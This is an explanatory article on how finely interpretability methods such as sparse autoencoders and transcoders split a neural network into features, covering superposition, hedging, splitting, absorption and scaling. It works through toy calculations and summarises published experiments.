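# Choosing how finely to decompose a neural network into features

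## How a network is decomposed and what grain means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from learned numbers, called weights, rather than hand-written rules. A large language model has billions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what such a network computes in terms people can understand. Most of its methods split the network, or the numbers that pass through it, into parts and then describe what each part does.

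Researchers have not settled how many parts a network should be split into. A few broad parts are quick to read, but each may combine several concepts. Many narrow parts can break one concept into fragments, or simply amount to a list of the data. Grain is how fine the split is, and researchers set it, knowingly or not, whenever they run a decomposition method.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

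A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which represent what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that became a standard test bed, the list is 768 numbers long.

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents or uses, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Early researchers hoped for the simplest arrangement, in which each feature has its own neuron, meaning one position in a layer's list of activations. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

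*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. The less interesting one is that the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating the axes back separates them.

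In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature must overlap with some of the others, so reading it also picks up a little of them. This interference would be ruinous if all the features were present all the time, but most are rare, and two overlapping features seldom occur together.

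Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the stored number is the first minus the second. A stored value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 is read as neither, which is wrong only when both are present. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this mistake happens on one input in 10,000. The reading has to be nonlinear, because it must set negative values to 0 when looking for the first feature and positive values to 0 when looking for the second. The best linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

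### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, only a few of which are present at once, it may be possible to learn those directions from many activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this. It is a small network with two halves, which researchers train on the activations from one chosen place in a larger network.

The encoder takes an activation vector x and turns it into a much longer list z:

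z = σ(Ux + b)

Each entry of z belongs to one latent. The matrix U holds a row of weights for each latent, which measures how strongly x matches what that latent looks for, and b shifts the result up or down. The function σ then sets negative or small values to zero, so most latents end up silent. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the ones that remain:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each latent has one column of D, which is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds a constant c. The columns of D together form the dictionary.

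Training adjusts both halves to make a loss small. In the form that Leask and colleagues give, its two main terms are

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty S for using many latents, weighted by the coefficient λ. Raising λ makes z sparser but the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, an SAE with a long enough z could copy its input in a dense code as unreadable as the original.

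Two numbers describe the resulting dictionary: its size, or width, which is the number of latents, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses an openly available GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 as an example of reasonable settings. On average, fewer than three in a thousand of its latents are active on a token.

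Researchers choose the width, which Shi and colleagues distinguish from the unknown number of features in the network. This is why researchers use the term "latents" and leave open whether a latent matches a feature. Nominal width can also mislead because some latents never fire. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live.

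A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this change is larger than it looks, because an SAE models what the activations contain, while a transcoder models a step of the computation.

### Grain and its two extremes

The coarsest decomposition treats the whole network as one part. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) remark that a researcher could stop there and declare the job done if the parts didn't have to be simple. This decomposition reproduces the network's behavior exactly but doesn't explain it.

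At the finest grain, every training input gets its own part. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose a network's weights rather than its activations, describe how to build such a decomposition. Each part is a small set of weights constructed to yield the original network's output on one training input, and it is switched on only for that input. Together, these parts reproduce the network's outputs on all the training data. One more part, which is never switched on, can hold the remaining difference so that all the parts add up to the original weights.

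But this giant lookup table, as Bushnaq and colleagues call it, is worthless as an explanation. It can be built from a record of inputs and outputs, without looking inside the network. Two networks that computed the same outputs in very different ways could therefore have the same table, so it can't be used to determine how either network works. It also has no entry for an input that was not in the training data.

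Ayonrinde and colleagues describe an SAE dictionary with one entry for every possible activation, so that exactly one latent is active at a time and L0 is 1. For GPT-2 reading passages of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, that means 50,257 to the power of 128 entries, a 602-digit number and far too many to train in practice. But this dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly, and no dictionary that reconstructs anything could be sparser, so a researcher who cared only about reconstruction and sparsity would have to rank it first.

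Training can unintentionally move a decomposition some way in this direction. Olah shows this with a toy network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The network uses two simple pieces per number, one for positive values and one for negative, and a transcoder trained on it normally finds those pieces. Olah then made one particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent for that single input, and the ordinary latents for the three places changed so that they were inactive on it, even though the network itself treats that input like any other. This happened because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. Olah offers the result as a preliminary note with low confidence. It establishes that sparsity pressure and repeated data are enough to cause this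 effect, but not how often the effect occurs in language models.

Between the extremes, three settings affect the grain. The most obvious is dictionary size: a larger dictionary tends to hold narrower latents, while one that is too small merges features that occur together. The second is the sparsity target, which the original SAE recipe controls indirectly through the coefficient λ. Later designs set it more directly, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token (TopK) or by fixing the average number over a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). As Ayonrinde and colleagues note, reaching the same reconstruction error with fewer active latents usually takes a larger dictionary, so increasing sparsity also pushes the decomposition towards the fine end.

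The remaining setting is the rule for grouping small parts into larger ones, which matters for methods that first cut very finely and then reassemble. Bushnaq and colleagues cut weight matrices into the simplest possible pieces and merge those that the network tends to need on the same inputs. A number α sets how reluctant the rule is to build big parts. In the simplest case, with two pieces that the network needs equally often, the rule merges them if

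α < r/(1 − r) × log₂(k)/2

where k is the number of parts and r is the probability that the network needs one piece, given that it needs the other. With 10,000 parts, setting α to 1 merges two pieces that coincide on as little as 13% of occasions. Setting it to 20 demands about 75%. The same pieces, from the same network, thus come out as a coarse decomposition or a fine one depending on a number that a researcher typed in.

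### Three things called faithfulness

One would like to settle the grain by asking which decomposition is most faithful to the network. Unfortunately the word covers three different achievements.

The weakest is reconstructing activations, which means that the rebuilt vector x̂ lies close to the original x. For an SAE, the reconstruction error in the loss measures how far apart the two vectors are at one place in the network.

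To test whether a decomposition preserves the network's output, the researcher replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the predictions change. This test can disagree with squared error, which weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained partly on the network's output used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the network's predictions, so nearly all of the 593 latents described something with little bearing on the output.

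The strictest demand is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the parts to match how the network computes its output. Olah compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list does not reveal which one ran. Shi and colleagues make the demand testable by requiring an explanation to predict how the network's internals and behaviour respond to changes that were not used to fit the explanation.

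Some real decompositions pass the output test but fail this one. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to stand in for the MLP layers (which process each token separately) of a four-layer language model, with the network's final output as the training target. During training, some of these transcoders always received the original network's activations. Tested the same way, the best of them raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations that the earlier transcoders had already altered, the increase rose to between 2.9 and 3.5. A transcoder that had copied its layer's computation would have done about equally well in both tests, so these had learned something that worked only on the original network's activations.

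Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, can fail in a different way. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, they can turn a computation that takes several steps into a sum of single steps. The explanation then matches the network's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps. The paper demonstrates this on a small logical network whose true workings are known in advance, so the mismatch is certain in that case, but the demonstration doesn't show how often it happens in other networks.

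So a good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient, as Bushnaq and colleagues say of their own method. In the extreme case, a lookup table reproduces the training outputs perfectly but explains nothing about the mechanism. This makes it harder to choose a grain, because the first two kinds of faithfulness are easy to measure, but the third, which would rule out the lookup table, is not.

### Five views on choosing the grain

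In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features, so no one would need to choose the grain. Leask and colleagues doubt this and advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the grain that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE (2025) nests small dictionaries inside larger ones during training, so that a single SAE holds several grains. Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grain in the network's weights. They split the weights into pieces so that the pieces not needed for a given input can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

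## Why small dictionaries merge concepts and large ones split them

An SAE's loss is the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Neither term depends on whether a latent matches a feature of the network, so training arrives at whatever directions make the loss small. If features occurred independently and the dictionary had a latent for each, those directions could be the features. But in language models, features often occur together. For example, every labrador is a dog, and blue things have shapes. The dictionary with the lowest loss then differs from the list of features, in ways that depend largely on how many latents it has.

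### Hedging: too few latents

Suppose the activations contain two features but the dictionary has only one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when the two features are correlated, the latent instead becomes a mixture of both.

The simplest case is a hierarchy, in which the second feature occurs only together with the first. Let p be the probability that the first occurs alone and q the probability that both occur. Give each feature a direction of length 1, at right angles to the other. Now tilt the latent by an angle θ from the first direction towards the second, and use the same direction for encoding and decoding. The expected reconstruction error is

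error(θ) = p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the latent matches the first feature exactly, and the error is q because the latent misses the second feature every time it occurs. The slope at that point is −2q, so a small tilt toward the second feature always lowers the error, and the minimum lies where tan 2θ = 2q/p. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, one of the pairs that Chanin and colleagues plot, the best tilt is about 17 degrees and the error drops from 0.10 to 0.07. The tilt helps because the second feature is sometimes present when the first is, and under squared error, including a small component of the second feature gives a lower error on average than including none.

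A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. The second feature never occurs without the first, so a latent that includes some of the second feature fires on exactly the same inputs as one that represents only the first. For p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the formula gives the second feature a share of the latent 0.24 times the first's, and Chanin and colleagues observed about a quarter in a trained example.

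They also tested weaker relations between the features. When the second feature was only more likely to occur with the first, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When the second was less likely to occur with the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and no penalty removed it. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first. In the correlated and anti-correlated cases, adding a second latent let the SAE learn both features correctly.

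Researchers tested a language model for hedging, in which a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model from 2024, and added 64 latents to each. They then trained each enlarged SAE and an unenlarged copy on the same additional 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, the part of the feature it contained should move out once that feature got its own latent. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. The result was far higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, than in the widest, which had 65,536, but it never reached zero. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 mattered much less. The measure has no natural scale, so it can be used to rank widths but not to determine how badly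 mixed a given latent is.

In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in these links and in others. This is the parent-and-child relation we would expect from the toy example.

### Splitting: more latents for the same concept

Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but also makes the latents narrower. In a classic example, from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Dorrell (2026) recounts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that a larger dictionary had three instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII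 text.

Both terms of the loss favour the split. Suppose every base64 token has a shared direction of length 1 plus a smaller component of length a that depends on which of the three kinds it is. A single base64 latent along the shared direction leaves an error of a² on every such token. Adding three latents for the smaller components brings the error to zero but makes two latents active on each token. Replacing the single latent with three, each pointing along the sum of the shared direction and one smaller component, also brings the error to zero, with only one latent active on each token. This takes three latents instead of four, because the general latent is no longer needed.

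Splitting also occurs in larger models. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They counted a split when adding a latent to a simple classifier raised its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. By that measure, sparser SAEs split more. The researchers don't consider this kind of splitting necessarily harmful, because a person can easily find both latents and recombine them.

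### Composition: latents for combinations

The three kinds of base64 are subdivisions of one concept, but an SAE can also learn latents for combinations of unrelated concepts.

Take objects that come in three colours and three shapes, with all nine combinations equally likely. Give each colour and each shape its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. Two dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly:

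| Dictionary | Latents | Active per object | Sum of active values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and one per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a latent for "blue square" and none for "blue". Its penalty is lower whether the SAE counts active latents or sums their values. The sum is lower because the diagonal of a unit square is shorter than two of its sides combined. So if the dictionary has room for nine latents, the nine combinations give the lowest loss, even though the six simple latents describe how the objects were generated.

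Only a dictionary's width limits how finely it can split concepts, and this limit is less restrictive than it seems. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 latents if each value has its own, or 100,000 if each combination of values does. Researchers now routinely train dictionaries with 100,000 latents.

Combinations can also take places in the dictionary that rare features could have had. Suppose each active latent adds a penalty of λ, and the dictionary has room for one more latent. A latent for "blue square" lowers the loss by λ each time a blue square appears, because one latent is active instead of two. A latent for a rare feature that the dictionary doesn't yet cover removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the loss by 1 − λ each time the feature appears. With λ = 0.1, the combination lowers the total loss more if blue squares are more than nine times as common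 as the rare feature. A dictionary can therefore split common things too finely while missing rare ones, and a single measure of its granularity would hide this. Leask and colleagues look for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions.

### Absorption: gaps in general latents

When a base64 latent splits into three narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a researcher comparing the two dictionaries can see that the original is gone. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and still seems to have the same meaning.

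In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one that responds to tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the token "short", but a different latent, which responds to variants of that word, does. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's does. But on this token it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent usually does, so it contributes about the same amount. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, which showed that the spelling task depended on that component.

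Their explanation of why this happens is a calculation with one parameter. Let f₁ be the general feature ("starts with S") and f₂ the specific one ("short"), again perpendicular and of length 1, with f₂ occurring only when f₁ does. The SAE has two latents, and a number δ between 0 and 1 fixes their weights:

- The first latent encodes with f₁ − δf₂ and decodes with f₁.
- The second latent encodes with f₂ and decodes with f₂ + δf₁.

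On an input that contains only f₁, the first latent has the value 1 and the second has 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. On an input that contains both, the first latent has the value 1 − δ and the second has 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. The sum of the two values is 2 − δ, however, so the penalty falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 0 the latents are the two features. At δ = 1 the first latent is silent whenever f₂ is present, and the second stands for both features at once. Between these ends reconstruction error is the same everywhere, so the penalty alone decides, and it is lowest at full absorption.

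The calculation lets the second decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, which understates the second latent's contribution to the penalty. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, so the second latent needs a value of √(1 + δ²). The sum of the latents' values still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the argument still holds. If the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values, it stays the same until δ reaches 1, when the count drops from two to one.

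The calculation doesn't show whether training ends there, because it compares SAEs only along a single line through the space of possible weights. The true minimum could lie off that line, or training could stop somewhere else. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a toy SAE with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only with another, it learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the remaining two.

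The absorption rate for language models is based on the first-letter task. A linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, identifies the tokens that have recognisable first-letter information. The rate is the share of these tokens on which all of the letter's own latents are inactive and another latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, has the dominant effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in Gemma Scope's 65,000-latent SAEs than in its 16,000-latent ones, and it rose as L0 fell. Absorption also occurred in SAEs trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several specific latents share the effect. It also covers only one task and roughly the first 17 layers of Gemma 2.

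Narrowing the dictionary therefore reduces absorption, such as when the "starts with S" feature misses "short", but increases hedging. Widening it has the opposite effect.

### What an optimal dictionary can keep apart

These results come from separate toy models, but Dorrell derives several of them from one condition. It applies to an idealised SAE with no encoder, where each latent can take whatever non-negative value is best for each input and the loss penalises the sum of these values. At an optimum, even a local one, no small change to the dictionary can lower the loss, and this restricts which pairs of latents it can contain.

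For two latents whose directions meet at an angle θ, we first subtract each latent's average from its values and rescale them so that the lowest becomes −1. The condition is that −cos θ lies within the range of each latent's rescaled values on the inputs where the other latent is off.

Independent, sparse features pass the test easily. For example, "square" still goes on and off while "blue" is off, so its range runs from −1 to at least 1 and includes every possible cosine. A dictionary with no room for colour-shape combinations can therefore still represent colour and shape separately. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also pass if their directions are at right angles.

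A hierarchy fails this condition. While "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two latents have the same direction and aren't two concepts. A small change shows the instability. If we lower the dog latent by a fraction ε of the labrador latent's value, and tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction to compensate, the reconstruction stays the same. The penalty, however, falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) times the labrador latent's average value, so it falls at any angle above zero. This works only because every labrador is a dog; if "labrador" were ever active without "dog", the change would push the dog latent below zero.

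This is the first step along the path from δ = 0 to δ = 1 in the absorption calculation, without assuming that the features are perpendicular. A dictionary can then become stable in two ways, both of which turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. In splitting, it has a latent for each breed and none for "dog". In absorption, it has a latent for labradors and another for dogs that aren't labradors. Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

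Hedging also occurs when the dictionary leaves a feature out. If it has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal dictionary must add some of the labrador direction to the dog latent, however different the two directions are. If it has a latent for each, the dog latent instead fails to fire on labradors.

Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops as dictionaries grow. In the limit, any input that activates two latents would have a lower loss with a single latent pointing in its direction, so an optimal dictionary can end up as a lookup table. Its size is still limited, because inputs that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term can share a latent, and another latent lowers the loss only if some input's reconstruction is off by more than a distance set by the penalty coefficient. Neither limit has much to do with concepts, which is one reason Ayonrinde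 and colleagues use description length to set one.

Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 small SAE, using the kind of web text it was trained on. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, about 14 million pairs, no pair broke the condition. The same SAE did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the test can detect violations. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including everywhere a certain grammatical latent was active. A dictionary could meet this necessary condition and still be far from the best one, but the result fits the idea that trained SAEs avoid hierarchies on familiar text.

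### A test with a known dictionary

All of this describes what is optimal. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested whether training gets there, using synthetic data with a known dictionary. The data had 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight present at a time. In some settings, some or all of the features formed parent-and-child pairs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten settings of nesting, penalty and width.

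The experiment distinguished two main outcomes. An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). It counted as merging features if some latent was very close to a weighted sum of two features but not close to either feature alone, as the "short" latent is under full absorption.

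None of the 200 fits produced a recovery or a merge. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. At least one feature had a match in 44 runs, and 0.42% of features had one across all runs. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped more than any change in penalty or nesting, but it raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%. A further 3,300 fits with a faster training procedure, covering the whole planned range of settings, also produced no recoveries or merges.

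This experiment doesn't refute the absorption results. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with about a quarter to a half of all latents active on an average input, whereas the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier has fewer than three in a thousand active. These SAEs had learned to copy their input using many latents at once, so their latents hardly matched the features even before nesting could interfere. Recovery failed even without nesting. Plascencia also tested only the original SAE design, which penalizes the sum of latent values, and only a single draw of the 256 feature directions. Still, the experiment is a warning that a small reconstruction error is no evidence that an SAE has found the features. It also shows that a proof about the best possible dictionary need not apply to the one that training produces.

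### When a parent displaces its children

In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse, in which one latent for a parent concept such as "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". The paper also calls this absorption, although it is closer to merging.

In their model each child has the parent's direction, of length 1, plus a component of its own with length α. Suppose k children are active on an input, and the penalty is λ for each active latent. Separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ, but it misses all the children's own components, which adds an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

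λ ≥ α² × k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, for instance, the parent is the better choice above λ = 0.5 if two children are active, and above about 0.31 if five are. The threshold is lower for children that differ little from their parent or often occur together. If only one child is active, the parent is never better, because either option uses one latent and the child's is exact. This case matters for words, since a single token is rarely both an apple and a banana.

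A direct comparison of the two losses on synthetic data agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs are a harder test, and they switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionary kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own components.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Pythia-160m, a small language model from 2023, using families of words from the WordNet database. For each family, they estimated the threshold and measured how much better the SAE's dictionary matched the parent's direction than the children's. The parent's advantage should be smaller in families with higher thresholds. They settled the procedure using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. Controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.61 across 75 families at layer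 6 and −0.91 across 41 families at layer 11. Groups of unrelated words showed no comparable correlation.

That is a respectable test on unseen data, but it supports a narrower claim than the formula. Their first, preregistered measure had failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where the theory required a negative one, and they developed the successful measure afterwards. The successful measure defines the family's direction differently at each of the two layers. It also uses family size in place of the number of active children, which is normally one for single words. They rule out hedging because encoder and decoder directions agree closely, but in Chanin and colleagues' account hedging affects both, so close agreement is no evidence against it. The findings suggest that tightly knit word families get a relatively strong shared direction, but leave it uncertain whether the loss comparison is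 the reason.

### Inferring the network's grain from a dictionary

A sparse dictionary's loss alone can make a latent too coarse or too fine, whatever the network contains. When Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into three, that did not show that the network has three base64 features or that it lacks a general one. Dorrell concludes that splitting probably isn't evidence that networks don't encode hierarchies, since an optimal sparse dictionary has to break up a hierarchy even when the network represents every level of it. Likewise, a "dog" latent with some labrador mixed in may come from a network that keeps the two fully distinct, if the dictionary has one latent too few.

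## The view that a large enough dictionary finds the true units

If a dictionary merges concepts because it has too few latents, the obvious remedy is to add more. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that if researchers kept widening the dictionary until nothing new appeared, the final latents would be a list of the network's own features.

Leask and colleagues call the members of such a list canonical units. The list must be unique, so that everyone who looks for it finds the same one, and complete, with no feature missing. Each unit must also be atomic, meaning that it isn't a combination of other units.

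### Why scaling looked promising

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic compared dictionaries of different sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Leask and colleagues, a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. In the same year, Gao and colleagues reported scaling laws for SAEs, in which the loss falls as a power law in the number of latents.

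A simple model explains why both findings encouraged the hope. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents among features. Feature i appears with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, and the expected loss is

loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it appears. Suppose every feature is discrete, either fully present or absent. A first latent for feature i then saves pᵢ(1 − λ), where λ is the penalty for each active latent, and further latents for the same feature save nothing. The best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features.

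Widening the dictionary would thus add features in order of frequency, which fits the finding that some chemical elements get features only in larger dictionaries. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), then with N latents, the part of the loss that more latents could still remove is proportional to N^−α, a smooth power law as in the scaling results. But a power law alone can't confirm that a large enough dictionary finds the true units, since the same model also produces one when features are not discrete and most of the latents are wasted.

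### Stitching dictionaries together

A wider dictionary could have a lower loss because it contains information that the narrower one lacks, or because it describes the same information with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues distinguish these cases with a method they call SAE stitching. They add the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to the output of a small one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent contains information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already represented that information, and the sum counts it twice.

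They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the latents into two groups by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 45 degrees). Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to lower its reconstruction error, while adding reconstruction latents tended to raise it.

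Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, error rises by 0.59 in the smaller SAE but only 0.29 in the larger one. Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

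The other 879 latents have to be swapped in, replacing the matching latents in the small SAE. These swaps nearly always lowered L0. Leask and colleagues added the novel latents and then swapped in the rest, moving in small steps from 768 latents to 12,288 through four doublings.

They conclude from the novel latents that small SAEs are incomplete. This does little to weaken the view that a large enough dictionary finds the true units, because that view doesn't require small dictionaries to be complete. The reconstruction latents are a bigger problem for it, because more than half of the larger SAE's latents represented things that the smaller SAE already covered. Some of these latents were also similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. A latent that had only split off from a broader one should resemble that one alone, so these looked more like combinations.

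The exact counts deserve little weight because they depend on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 by looking at where extra latents stopped helping, but the same procedure gave 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in the first case and redundant in the second.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic with their meta-SAE, which approximates each latent's decoder direction using a few meta-latents, the entries of a smaller dictionary. They applied it to the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE, using 2,304 meta-latents with about four active for each direction.

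The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. As a broader check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough.

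The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So the large dictionary's latents are built to a fair extent from those of the small dictionary.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, and some of the remainder could be a component that belongs to Einstein alone. If so, absorption would produce the same result by folding part of a general scientist feature into the Einstein latent. The experiment therefore shows that the SAE's latents are often not atomic, but it does not show whether the network has atomic features that these latents obscure. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They also studied only two small models and no dictionary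 near the size of Anthropic's.

### When one feature takes up many latents

So far we have treated a feature as a single direction that is absent or present to some degree. If every feature is like this, then when a latent splits into seven, the new latents represent seven alternatives, each of which may have its own direction. But the seven could also be points within one continuous feature, as red, green and blue are points in a space of colours.

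Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the points in between are meaningful too. A curved, low-dimensional shape like this loop is called a feature manifold. A dictionary could have a latent for each day, which would suggest seven separate concepts rather than one continuous shape.

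An SAE can cover a manifold with almost any number of latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1, and the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose into the dozens. With four latents at right angles, reconstructing a point midway between two neighbours takes both latents, with values that sum to 1.41. With 24 latents, neighbours are only 15 degrees apart and the sum is 1.01. A penalty on this sum therefore favours ever finer tilings of the circle, even though the circle's structure stays the same.

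In a large dictionary, those extra latents could have gone to rare features. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it receives n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so for α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times wider finds about five times as many features. The total loss still follows a power law, now with exponent β, and a researcher watching the loss would see steady progress. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and left all the others discrete. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found 3 million features, and the one manifold took nearly all the remaining latents.

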